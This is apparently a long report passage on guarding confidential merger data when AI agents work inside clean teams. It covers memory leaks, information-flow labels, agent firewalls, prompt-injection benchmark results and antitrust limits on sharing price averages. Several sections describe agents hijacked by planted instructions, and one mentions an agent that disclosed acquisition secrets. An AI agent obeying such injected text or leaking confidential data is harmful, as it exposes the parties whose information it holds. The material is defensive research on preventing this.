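An agent with lasting memory loses the advantage of a fresh start. Ding and colleagues call agents "always-on" if their behaviour depends on what they stored earlier, such as a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks. Companies want such agents because they can avoid repeating work and adapt to their users. But the same memory can carry private information from one user or session to another if nobody enforces limits on who may use it. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on the subject and found that researchers had concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling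 it or giving it up.

Shared memory can leak information even when every agent does its job well. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps a research group run experiments. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared "playbook" to improve its later work. Those methods are clues to research the scientist has not published. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal that research.

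The clean agent could reveal B's confidential information without copying any prices. After comparing the two lists, it might save a lesson for future projects, such as "Check the hospital accounts first, because B earns almost nothing on them." The lesson would be useful for estimating savings, but A's pricing agent would also learn from it that B has little room to cut its hospital prices.

One solution is to restrict what an agent may keep in permanent memory. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a design for legal agents, keeps general material there, such as statutes, deadline rules and synonyms, and excludes client identities and facts about particular matters. A could let the clean agent keep a formula for calculating transport savings, but no numbers or observations about B. Somebody would still have to check each entry, because the lesson about hospital accounts looks like general advice.

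Separate memory stores are safer than a pooled one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the MemLeak experiments, which used synthetic users and found that a search of a pooled memory returned other users' entries. Each of three measures could block this route: dividing the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership before the agent uses what it has retrieved. The last two work only if each entry is labeled with the right owner. If the clean agent saves its lesson under A's name, an ownership check will let A's pricing agent read it.

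Summaries make labelling harder. According to *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agent memory systems described in existing surveys either keep adding entries or condense them into summaries. A summary of ten notes may still contain B's margin after somebody deletes the note that recorded it. A separate store that A can delete entirely avoids this problem, provided nobody has copied from it.

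### One orchestrator over both sides

Separate memories do not help much if the same orchestrator reads everything. Suppose A's orchestrator sends the clean agent to study B's price lists, reads its working notes, and then writes the pricing agent's instructions. B's prices are now in the orchestrator's context and can influence those instructions, even if the two subagents never exchange a message.

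Telling the orchestrator to keep the two jobs apart is weak protection. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, developers typically train language models to serve one user in one context, and the models do not reliably keep different parties' information separate.

Checking each agent's permissions is not enough either. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) describes a company in which one agent is allowed to read a deal room and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The barrier fails only if information from the deal room reaches the message, and a list of permitted actions cannot show whether it did. Software that labels data and tracks the labels can help, as the section on enforcement explains.

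*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that one company operates or that run on the same infrastructure. It also mentions a 2025 incident in which a startup's AI agent accidentally disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition.

A and B have two practical options. An outside consultant could run the clean agent with its own orchestrator and storage, and send A only the results that lawyers have approved. This follows the FTC's advice on consultants and is the safer choice. A could instead use a conventional program as the orchestrator, which can start the clean agent and deliver the agent's files without putting them into any model's context. A's administrators might still be able to open those files, so A would have to restrict their access too.

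### Harvey's account of law-firm barriers

Harvey sells AI tools to law firms. Its usual customer already has software that checks for conflicts and limits who may open each client's documents. In *Agents and Ethical Walls*, a post on Harvey's website, Pereyra (2026) argues that these controls work because a person asks for a particular document and the system can grant or refuse the request. He gives three reasons why agents are different and strain these controls.

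Agents find their own documents. A lawyer might ask an agent to review the buyer's promises in a sale contract, and the agent might retrieve 50 files. One could belong to another client with a similar name or have been misfiled. Pereyra considers the barrier broken as soon as the agent reads a restricted file, even if the lawyer never sees the result.

An agent that keeps its memory between matters can also carry facts from one client's matter into a conflicting one. Lawyers are supposed to recognise such a conflict and decline the work, but an agent will use whatever is in its context.

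The remaining problem is supervising agents at scale. Pereyra estimates that a junior lawyer reviews 30 to 50 documents a day, which a supervisor can reasonably follow. An agent can process hundreds in minutes, and the supervisor sees only the final product.

One of Pereyra's remedies is to deny access when the system is unsure, so that the agent skips the document and reports the uncertainty, even if its work is less complete. Many document systems instead grant access and record it for later review, on the assumption that a lawyer who opens the wrong file will notice. If the clean agent could not tell whether it was allowed to read a supply contract, it would leave the contract out and report the omission, and A's managers would know that the savings estimate might be too low.

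He thinks the most important design decision is to confine each agent to one client matter, along with its documents, conversations and output. He also advises firms to connect AI tools to their existing conflict software, because a second set of rules is likely to leave gaps.

In July 2026 Harvey made this connection generally available for Intapp's barrier software. Harvey (2026) says more than 70 of the 100 largest US law firms use that software. The connection copies a firm's existing barriers into Harvey, updates them when they change, blocks access it cannot confirm and logs each decision.

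Both companies have a commercial interest in this account. Pereyra called information barriers "the most important unsolved problem in legal AI", and four months later his company was selling a product to address it. The product requires two licences, and the launch announcement gives no figures for how often it misses a leak or wrongly blocks a document. The product also cannot correct a barrier that the firm set up badly.

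The argument is sound on retrieval and scale, which would be problems for any firm that lets agents search its files. The memory problem depends more on how the firm designs its system. A firm that starts a fresh agent for each matter, with no shared store, largely avoids the problem but loses what the agent learned from earlier work.

### AI tools in merger clean rooms

Merging companies already use AI in this work. *The Deal Team's New Colleague*, a client alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, cites a 2026 report by the consultancy Bain in which about 45% of people who work on mergers used AI, more than double the share a year earlier. They used it most in due diligence. According to the alert, estimates of merger savings that once took weeks now take days.

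According to Deloitte's *5 ways GenAI can elevate the value of your M&A clean room*, generative AI tools can help lawyers approve documents for the clean room, find and correct inconsistent data, and compare files number by number. They can also combine clean-room data with other sources and answer users' questions about the combined data. Deloitte advises on mergers and presents these uses as opportunities.

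The last two uses need more care than Deloitte's description suggests. A tool that combines sources could match customer 17 to the hospital, just as a bidder could by using the delivery schedule. Anyone who can question the tool about the clean-room data should count as a member of the clean team, because a manager at A who asks "Where is B weakest?" could learn as much from the answer as from the price list.

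Before A uploads B's data to any AI tool, it should also check the non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Bloomberg Law's *Non-Disclosure Agreement Drafting Must Account for AI's Risks* (2026) warns that employees who paste another company's information into consumer AI tools while trying to do their jobs may be breaking such agreements.

*AI and M&A NDAs* (2026), from the law firm KJK, explains how a buyer could breach an NDA by sharing deal information with an AI provider. Most NDAs let the buyer share information only with its "Representatives", such as employees and professional advisers, and an AI provider may not qualify. The provider may also keep information that the buyer has promised to return or destroy, or use it to improve its models when the NDA allows the buyer to use it only to assess the deal.

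Whether a company may share deal data with its AI provider depends on the wording of the NDA. The NDA between EQT and Intertek, attached to MDC Industry Holding Company's *Project Nucleus* (2026), permits disclosure to a party's "Agents" if they strictly need the information for the deal. "Agents" here means people and firms such as employees, advisers, consultants and contractors. A company could argue that its AI provider is a contractor, but it would be harder to argue that the provider strictly needs the data if the clean team could do the same work without the provider. The NDA allows copies to remain in automatic backups, but they stay confidential, and nobody may use them to train a model for other customers.

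KJK reports that some sellers now prohibit public AI tools, or require written consent before a buyer uses any AI. Others accept private systems whose providers promise to isolate the data, delete it on request and keep it out of training. A would be wise to get B's written consent and to list the AI provider as an outside adviser in the clean team agreement, so that the provider gives the same undertaking as a human consultant.

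The agent's own notes need the same treatment as the files. The NDA between EQT and Intertek defines confidential information to include anything a party prepares from it. Under similar terms, the clean agent's summaries, saved lessons and draft estimate would all be B's confidential information, even though A's software wrote them.

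## Enforcing the barrier inside an agent system

Companies reinforce signed undertakings with practical controls. They put clean-team documents in a restricted data room that only listed members can open, and often disable downloading, printing and e-mailing. They also keep the team's working files on a separate drive, where colleagues' searches will not find them. These controls make copying difficult but don't affect what members remember.

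For an AI model, reading a document means copying it, although all of this assumes that the two are separate. When the clean agent opens B's price list, the software copies the list into the agent's context, and anything the agent writes afterwards may contain part of it. Disabling downloads achieves little if the agent can put the same figures in a message, a saved note or a search query.

An agent can act only through software, so every message, file and tool call passes through a program that A can control. This lets A check everything that leaves the clean agent, which it couldn't do with employees, who can talk to each other at lunch.

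### Three strengths of control

The weakest control is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Never reveal B's prices outside the clean team." It is easy to write and may often work. But Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call such instructions a best-effort heuristic, because nothing guarantees that the model will comply. The model may misunderstand the rule or read text written to override it. The instruction also leaves the model to judge whether "B earns almost nothing on the hospital" reveals a price.

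An access check is stronger because ordinary software performs it before the agent reads anything. If A's pricing agent requests B's price list, the software looks up the permitted readers and refuses, however the agent words its request. The check is equivalent to the locked data room. It works well for agents that should never see the list, but it can't control what the clean agent does after opening the list.

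*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. In its example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records could process them on its own computer or send them to an online analysis service. Using the service would disclose the records to another company, even though the assistant was entitled to read them. The clean agent would make the same kind of disclosure if it used an outside spreadsheet service to add up the savings.

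Information-flow control covers this later stage by labeling data, carrying the labels to everything derived from it, and blocking flows the labels forbid. A would normally use all three controls. The access check keeps most agents away from B's data, flow control limits where the few that need it can send it, and the instruction reduces how often the clean agent attempts something the software has to block.

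### How labels follow information

The idea comes from military computing. In 1973 D. Elliott Bell and Leonard La Padula of the MITRE Corporation published a model in which every document and every user has a security level. Suppose the levels, from least to most sensitive, are "public", "internal" and "clean team". Two rules apply:

- **No reading up.** A user may not read a document above the user's own level. A's pricing agent, at "internal", can't open a "clean team" file.
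- **No writing down.** A user working at one level may not write to a lower one. The clean agent, at "clean team", can't write to an "internal" folder.

The first rule is an access check. The second is less intuitive because it prevents even a trustworthy user from writing an innocent memo to someone at a lower level. That restriction makes sense when nobody can be sure what the memo will contain, as when a language model writes it.

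Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a design for agents that keep results between tasks, express the principle as a condition on every flow:

*C*(source) ⊑ *C*(destination),

where *C* is the level of confidentiality and ⊑ means "is no more sensitive than".

A single ladder of levels is too simple for a merger, since A's managers and B's managers each hold secrets that the other may not see. A better label lists the permitted readers, so a document with fewer readers is more sensitive. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels of this kind in Fides, a system developed at Microsoft. When an agent combines several documents, only people allowed to read all of them may read the result. If the documents in its context have reader sets *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ, the label on its output is their intersection:

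*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ.

Before each message or tool call, the software compares this label with the set of recipients, *M*. It allows the message or call only if every recipient is a permitted reader (*M* ⊆ *R*).

Suppose an outside lawyer, A's pricing agent and A's integration-planning agent might each receive the clean agent's work. The lawyer may read everything. The pricing agent may read A's price list, but only the lawyer and the clean agent may read B's.

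| Step | What the clean agent does | Who else may read its output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives its instructions, which contain no secrets | Lawyer, pricing agent, planning agent |
| 2 | Reads A's price list | Lawyer, pricing agent |
| 3 | Reads B's price list | Lawyer |
| 4 | Saves the note "B charges customer 17 $10 for gloves" | Lawyer |
| 5 | Tries to send the pricing agent a message | Lawyer, so the software blocks the message |
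| 6 | Sends a draft estimate to the lawyer | Lawyer, so the software delivers it |

Step 4 prevents the accident in which A's pricing agent found the clean agent's note by searching the project folder. The note now carries the same label as B's price list, so the software leaves it out of the pricing agent's search results.

In step 5, the software blocks the message whatever it contains, even if it is only "I have finished with the hospital account." Software can't reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a particular sentence, so it assumes all of them did. Costa and colleagues mention a less cautious method from other researchers, which finds the documents that influenced an answer and then generates the answer again from those documents alone, so the new answer needs only those documents' labels.

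A second kind of label tracks how far the system can trust its data. The idea goes back to a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE. A result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. An agent that has read an e-mail from a stranger may have read text written to hijack it, so the software treats its next actions as untrusted and may stop it from making a payment. Trust labels also matter for confidentiality, because a hijacked agent might try to send out B's prices.

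### What labels can miss

An agent's actions can reveal a secret without containing it. Suppose the clean agent requests a copy of A's hospital contract only when B's price is lower than A's. Anyone who sees the request and knows the rule can tell that B is cheaper. Costa and colleagues guarantee protection only against direct flows of data, because blocking indirect ones would stop an agent from using almost any visible tool after reading confidential data. Girrens and Wang are stricter, and if a plan includes the step "if B is cheaper, request the contract", their software gives the request the same label as B's price.

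Labels must also keep their meaning when they pass between programs. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the agent's credential for the mail service lets it send mail to anyone. The mail service could check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to someone else. A tool's risks can also change without anyone noticing, for example if a file converter starts forwarding its input to an outside service but keeps the same name and settings.

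Flow control also can't correct wrong labels. If the clean agent saves a lesson about B under A's name, flow control treats it as information about A, and it likewise enforces any mistakes the lawyers made when sorting the information.

### One sensitive read can restrict all later work

Intersecting reader sets can shrink a label but never enlarge it. After step 3, B's price list has been in the clean agent's context, so the agent can write only to the lawyer. It can't ask the integration-planning agent which warehouse software B uses, because even the question might reveal something. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that further reading can't clear such a block. Clearing it requires some other change, such as an authorised person approving the particular message.

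The software is much stricter here than the corporate practice it replaces. A human clean team member who has studied B's prices can still email a colleague about a meeting, because the company trusts the member to leave the prices out.

The clean agent could ask its harmless questions first and open B's list last, but it won't always know in advance what to ask. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use sensitive data without restricting the whole task.

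When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, Fides stores the data separately and gives the main model only a name for it, such as "price_list_1". The model can use that name to send the list to a program that calculates savings, without reading the list itself. Fides checks that the program may receive the list, then inserts the real data and runs the program.

When a task requires a model to read the hidden material, Fides uses a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which separates a privileged model from a quarantined one. The privileged model plans the work and can call tools but doesn't see the sensitive or untrusted data. The quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. Its answer goes into another hidden variable, which the privileged model can pass on without reading.

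Sometimes the privileged model's next step depends on part of the answer. Fides can limit the quarantined model to "yes" or "no", or to a fixed list of options, and record this limit in the label. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text. But ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify B's glove price to the cent if A already knows it falls within a range of about $10. Whoever approves such exceptions should also limit the number of questions.

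*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also lets the isolated model use tools. In its system, ELBA, an agent can start a subagent whose label becomes stricter as it reads, while the parent's label stays the same. The subagent can call any tool that its current label permits, then return a sealed result that the parent can pass on without opening. A subagent can have tighter restrictions than its parent but never looser ones. The paper suggests using a separate subagent for each customer, with access only to that customer's data. A consulting firm could do the same for rival clients.

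ELBA's agents act by writing short programs in Haskell, a programming language with a way to declare in advance what kinds of action a program may take. Before each program runs, a checker rejects it if it would take any other kind of action.

**Using a disposable branch.** APPA lets an ordinary agent create a temporary copy of itself to read sensitive material. The copy starts with the same context and label as its parent, and its own label becomes more restrictive as it reads. Before the copy starts, the parent fixes the form of the answer. For example, the parent might ask whether B's stock would fit into A's main warehouse and request a number of pallets between 0 and 5,000. APPA rejects free text, checks that the answer has the right form, and deletes the copy's transcript.

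Checking the form of an answer doesn't make the answer less confidential. Kravchenko and colleagues require a separate rule, set in advance, before the parent can treat the answer as less sensitive than its source. Deleting the branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an e-mail.

APPA also works out what label a call would produce before letting it run. One of its test tasks includes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it to someone in a single step. APPA blocks this call before the read, whereas a system that checked only the agent's current label would allow it, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA then reports what could make the action permissible, such as completing an earlier step or getting approval for that one call.

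**Checking the whole plan first.** SPA has a model write a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then calculates the label each result would carry and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule. If the plan passes, ordinary software follows it exactly. The planning model never receives what the tools return, so nothing in B's price list can change the plan.

SPA also keeps labels on stored results. If the clean agent saves a table of prices, the planning model is later given only a description of it, such as "prices by customer". A plan can retrieve the table, but the table keeps its original label, and summarising it doesn't make the label less restrictive.

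The drawback is that the planning model can't adjust its plan in response to what the tools find, and it can't try again if the checker rejects the plan.

**Checking each message for each recipient.** In some multi-agent systems, every message goes to every agent, as in a group chat. *Maris* (Cui, Li et al., 2025) checks such a message once for each recipient. It can deliver the full message to one agent, mask certain fields for another, and block it for a third. If the clean agent reported on customer 17 to the whole group, the lawyer would receive the price, while A's planning agent would see "[MASKED]" in its place.

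Maris rules can also depend on time and earlier events. In one test, an agent could contact patients only if another agent had looked up their details within the past hour. In another, agents could no longer retrieve a supplier's data once it withdrew consent. A similar rule could let A cut off access to B's data as soon as the deal fails.

This approach avoids most of the problem of accumulating labels, because a masking rule depends only on the current message and not on everything the sender has read. But it requires agents to send messages with declared fields, and it protects less, because a rule that masks the "price" field wouldn't by itself mask the same price in a "comments" field.

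### What the tests found

Researchers have mostly tested these systems by planting text meant to redirect an agent. The best-known test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Bench-Corp, which Kravchenko and colleagues used for APPA, has 20 longer business tasks involving approvals and confidential files.

| System | Tested by | Test and models | Successful attacks or violations, without and with protection | Tasks completed, without and with protection |
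|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fides | Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152, then 0 | 84%, then 50% |
| SPA | Girrens and Wang | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.4%, then 0% | 53%, then 29% |
| APPA | Kravchenko and colleagues | Bench-Corp, three 2026 models | 30-39.5%, then 0% | 90-92.5%, then 88-90% |
| Maris | Cui and colleagues | Hospital and travel tasks, GPT-4o mini | 75-100%, then 0% | 100% with protection |

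The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks, models and rules differ. "Without protection" means an ordinary agent for Fides, and for SPA it means the same plan-first design with flow control switched off. The Fides completion rates are simple averages over the four AgentDojo settings when nobody attacks.

That difference explains SPA's low starting figure. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so flow control prevented only the last four of 949 while cutting completed tasks by almost half. About 53% of runs ended because the checker rejected the plan. In a second test that spread each task over several requests, flow control reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, and the attack rate was 0.2%. The 0.2% includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

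Newer models also resist these particular attacks on their own, so the barrier is needed less often, but it still works when a model fails. Zhou and colleagues found that four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, withstood all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tests without any policy enforcement. To test the barrier separately from the model's judgement, they then forced subagents to follow the planted instructions. With policies, all 735 attacks failed, compared with 425 to 621 without them, depending on the model. However, the policies also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67-76% to 40-48%.

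How many tasks an agent completes depends heavily on what happens after a block. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent subject to the same kind of checks as Fides completed about 42% of tasks, and hiding data in variables raised this to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gain from hiding data was 16 percentage points instead of 8. In the APPA tests, one model completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. This fell to 56.5% without the disposable branches, and to 35% without the advice on how to proceed after a block. Neither change let any attacks through.

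APPA completed far more Bench-Corp tasks than two versions of Fides, which completed 36-46% and let 26-35% of attacks succeed. But the comparison is weak evidence against the Fides design, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the Fides policies themselves and left out several rules that the tasks required, such as limits on exact recipients and the order of approvals. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 shorter tasks, APPA again let no attacks through and completed 64-77% of tasks. Both Fides versions completed more tasks than APPA with one of the three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but they let some attacks through.

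A more serious limitation for A and B is that most of these results concern trust, not secrecy. Fides can hide confidential data, but in the tests it hid data only because the data was untrusted. SPA rejected plans mainly because they used untrusted information in sensitive actions. The clean agent has a different problem, since B's price list is trustworthy but very few people may read it. These tests don't measure how much useful work the list's confidentiality label would block.

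The Maris tests are closer to the clean team's situation. In 75-80% of the hospital tests, the unprotected group chat sent patients' names and phone numbers to agents that didn't need them. In every unprotected travel test, the hotel agent received passport numbers and other flight details. With Maris, these violations stopped, the agents completed every task, and running time increased by about 5% on average. But each set had only 20 tasks, and the researchers wrote rules for the specific fields they wanted to protect. A merger would involve more varied documents and less predictable questions.

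A more selective rule may also reduce the amount of useful work lost. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a system that records which earlier events could have influenced each action. One of its example policies blocks an outgoing message only if the message depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input. They report that FORGE matched the security of information-flow control on AgentDojo and preserved substantially more useful work. A couldn't use that example policy unchanged, because the clean agent could send B's prices to A's pricing agent by mistake, and the leak would be just as serious without any untrusted input. The rule would have to block messages that depend on sensitive data even when no untrusted input is involved.

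### Narrowing what crosses in both directions

The designs so far mostly control agents within one system. But A's planning agent must also exchange messages with B's planners, who may have their own agents and whose software A doesn't control. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) proposes two filters for such conversations. In its example, an assistant that holds a user's personal data talks to a travel company's agent. Each filter reduces information to what the task needs.

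**The language converter** handles incoming messages. For each type of task, the system has a closed list of fields and the values each may take. In travel planning, "room type" might allow "standard", "deluxe" or "suite", while "price per night" must be a number. The list has no field for general remarks. An incoming message passes through three stages:

1. A language model extracts the relevant facts and puts them in the fields.
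2. Ordinary software checks every field and removes anything that the list doesn't permit.
3. The software replaces names and other free text with codes such as "hotel_3".

The assistant receives only the result, not the original message, so persuasive language or hidden instructions can't reach it as text. The model in the first stage might still be misled, but it can't add a new field or put a sentence where the checker expects a number. When the assistant replies, the software restores the real names.

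Such a filter could also block secrets that A shouldn't receive from B. For example, the e-mail from B's IT manager mentioned the March launch of an ordering system and a coming cut in glove prices. If the list has fields for a system's name and its launch month, the planning agent receives "ordering system" and "March". The filter drops the price cut because the list has no field for it. A would have to run the converter outside its commercial teams, because the first stage reads the whole e-mail.

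**The data abstraction filter** makes the user's own information less precise. A street address might become "the Paris area", and an exact age might become "adult". The lawyers for A and B did the same by hand when they gave B's spare warehouse space as a broad range.

To limit what leaves the user's system, this filter sits between the stored data and the assistant instead of checking outgoing messages, so the assistant never receives the exact address. The filter receives only the data and a set of rules, not the conversation, so the travel company's agent can't influence it. It does much the same job as a lawyer who blacks out part of a document before uploading it to a data room.

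A language model writes the rules for both filters from example conversations. It uses only normal conversations for the converter, to keep the list of fields short. For the abstraction filter, it also uses conversations in which an outside agent asked for too much, because that filter needs examples of both proper and improper disclosure. The abstraction filter's rules were 54 to 203 lines long, depending on the type of task.

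### The ConVerse results

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on ConVerse, a benchmark with 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. Privacy attacks are attempts to obtain personal data that the task doesn't require, and security attacks are attempts to make the assistant act against its user's wishes. Averaged over the three areas, the filters cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2%, and that of security attacks from 60.4% to 3.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked private data in 16.8% of privacy attacks, down from 72.9%.

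Tests of each filter alone, using GPT-5 on the travel tasks, show that they do different work:

| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Language converter only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The converter alone stops nearly all the security attacks, and the small increase with both filters is within the margin of error. Protecting private data takes both filters, because the converter removes many improper requests before the assistant sees them, and the abstraction filter limits the harm if the assistant still shares too much.

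The filters had little effect on the quality of the work. In the travel privacy tests, GPT-5's plans scored 8.42 out of 10 with the filters and 8.07 without them, and covered about 96% of the required goals either way. Sharing coarser data also protected privacy much better than passing or blocking each item whole. On a subset of the travel tests, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against a pass-or-block system, compared with 5.5% against the two filters. The pass-or-block system failed because the task often needed some version of the data, and the system then released all of it.

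Most of the remaining privacy failures involved the right type of information in too much detail, such as an exact sum where a range would have been enough. Sometimes a permitted field contained free text with further details. A and B could easily have the same problem if a "delivery notes" field included customer names.

About three-quarters of the remaining security failures came from valid offers that didn't suit the user, such as unnecessary insurance. The converter checks that a price is a number, but not whether it is true or fair. The filters also don't check whether several coarse facts together identify someone.

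### What the design gives up in open-ended work

The filters work best when designers can list in advance what the two sides will need to discuss. They suit hotel bookings and many routine merger exchanges, such as those about software versions and launch dates. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect more difficulty with general problem-solving, writing code and open-ended collaboration, where much of the useful information is free text. Replacing that text with codes would protect the assistant but might remove information it needs to do the job. The researchers leave open exactly which tasks are suitable.

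Suppose B's warehouse manager writes, "The new scanners fail when the loading doors are open in winter, so we should move them before we connect the two systems." This message is useful and harmless, but hard to predict. Unless somebody has created a field for it, the planning agent will never see it, and A may install the same scanners in the same place. Adding a "comments" field would let the message through, but information about the price cut could get through the same way. A and B could use the filters for routine exchanges and have a lawyer review messages that don't fit the existing fields.

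## Releasing results across the barrier

A's managers need some results from the clean agent, such as an estimate of how much the merger would save, and any answer carries some information out of the clean team. An approved disclosure of this kind is a release, which computer scientists call declassification. Under the FTC guidance, a report from a clean team or consultant to other business staff should contain only "blinded, aggregated versions" of sensitive data, and a lawyer should review it before anyone circulates it. Blinding hides whose figures the report uses, and aggregating combines them into totals or averages.

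Blinding, or removing firms' names from the data, does little in a merger of two firms, since each firm knows that any figure that isn't its own must be the other's. Protection therefore depends mostly on aggregation, but an aggregated report can still reveal confidential information even when it contains no prices.

*Example – A savings figure that reveals a cost*

A buys 100,000 cases of gloves a year at $7 each. The clean agent reports that buying A's gloves on B's terms would save $50,000 a year. One of A's managers divides $50,000 by 100,000 cases, gets 50 cents, and now knows that B pays $6.50 a case.

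The clean agent could instead report a single figure, $2 million, for all 50 products that both firms sell. Nobody could work out B's cost for gloves from that total. But suppose the agent revises its estimate a week later to leave out gloves, and reports $1.95 million. The manager can then do the same division with the $50,000 difference between the two reports.

### How averages give away prices

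Average prices can reveal confidential data in the same way. Suppose A charges $10 for a case of surgical masks and learns that the mean of A's and B's prices is $11. A can work out that B charges $12, because the two prices must add up to $22.

A larger group helps until somebody releases a second average for nearly the same group. If five distributors average $10.80, their prices add up to $54. If four of them average $10.50, those four add up to $42, so the fifth charges $12. In general, if *n* firms have a mean price of *m*ₙ, and the mean without one of them is *m*ₙ₋₁, the missing firm's price is

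*p* = *n* × *m*ₙ − (*n* − 1) × *m*ₙ₋₁.

To do this sum, the reader needs to know how many firms are in each average. Many published averages also give more weight to firms that sell more, so the reader has to estimate each firm's share too. In an industry with a handful of well-known firms, a sales director can often guess both.

Even a single average can reveal a dominant firm's approximate price. Suppose one firm sells 70% of all masks at $12, and two others sell 15% each at $10. The weighted average is $11.40. Either small firm can remove its own sales from that figure and find that the other two average about $11.65, only 35 cents below the large firm's price.

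### The former safety zone

US agencies used to publish thresholds that dealt with these risks. Danks, O'Toole and Stephen (2026), in *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage*, trace them to a 1996 policy on health care, which the agencies later extended to other industries. It created a "safety zone" that generally permitted competitors to exchange data on prices or wages if:

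- a third party managed the exchange
- the data was more than three months old
- at least five firms contributed, and none supplied more than 25% of the data by weight
- the results were aggregated enough to hide what any one firm charged or paid.

In the mask example, A could have seen the five-firm average of $10.80 under the zone if no firm was too large. A could then work out that the other four firms average $11, but not that one of them charges $12. The zone would have excluded the four-firm average, but it had no explicit rule against comparing a six-firm average with a five-firm one. A and B could not have used the zone for a survey of only their own prices.

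The Department of Justice withdrew the policy in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Justice Department officials argued that algorithms had changed the competitive value of different kinds of data. In December 2024, both agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

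In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement, which they had not released by July. The replacement may not restore fixed thresholds. Danks and colleagues note that, days after the request, the Justice Department told a court that judges must examine the precise features of each exchange.

For now, the department's settlements with Agri Stats and RealPage are the most detailed evidence of what it will accept. They include specific numbers, though they bind only those two companies and reflect the facts of their industries.

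### Agri Stats

Agri Stats collected data on prices, costs and production from competing US chicken, pork and turkey processors, and sold them reports comparing their results. The data came straight from the processors' accounting systems. Weekly reports used figures 6 to 13 days old, and monthly ones used figures 30 to 60 days old, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

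For each product, a sales report showed a processor how its price compared with the national average, how much more it could earn by charging that average, and where its price ranked, such as fifth out of six. A processor near the bottom could raise its price fairly safely, because its customers would find few cheaper suppliers. Some product categories had only two participants, so each could use its own price and sales to estimate the other's price.

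The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price shown as low in Agri Stats' reports as to cut one shown as high. After controlling for other factors, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when processors stopped taking part. Agri Stats replied that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases, and that its reports were like benchmarking studies that help firms cut costs. The parties settled in May 2026, just before trial, so no court decided who was right.

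The proposed judgment, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), would last up to ten years. The court has ordered Agri Stats to follow it while the approval process continues. Its main limits are:

- **Prices.** Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports. A subsidiary, Express Markets, may continue its broader price reports, which anyone can buy.
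- **Age.** Other data must be at least 45 days old on average. Where it reflects a production decision, the processor must have made that decision at least 90 days earlier.
- **Detail.** With a few exceptions, such as data on animal feed, Agri Stats may report only totals, averages and averages for each quarter of the range. In reports that cover at least half of US sales in a segment, totals and averages need data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70%. Each quartile average needs at least three facilities.
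- **Identity.** Reports may not name or count the participants, or rank them. A processor may learn which quartile it falls into.
- **Access.** Most reports must be available to anyone in the United States, so grocers can use them when they negotiate.

The ban on disclosing the number of participants makes subtraction harder, because a reader who doesn't know that number can't turn an average back into a total. The minimum of three processors gives weaker protection. The mask example, in which a small firm came within 35 cents of the largest firm's price, would just satisfy both the three-firm minimum and the 70% cap. The quartile rule also doesn't require the three facilities to belong to different companies.

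The government was stricter about prices. Express Markets may add a product category only if at least five processors make the product, none of them accounts for more than half of the product's sales, and three buyers have asked for the category.

A and B cannot copy the access rule. Publishing B's costs would put A and B's customers on a more equal footing, but it would also give those costs to every other distributor.

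### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents for apartments. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the company collected rents, discounts, lease terms and future vacancies from competing landlords, updated nightly. It combined this data and used it to recommend prices to each landlord every day. The software could therefore take a rival's rent into account without the landlord needing to see it.

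RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the judge's approval in May 2026. The case against some landlords continued, and in September the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with one of them, Pinnacle.

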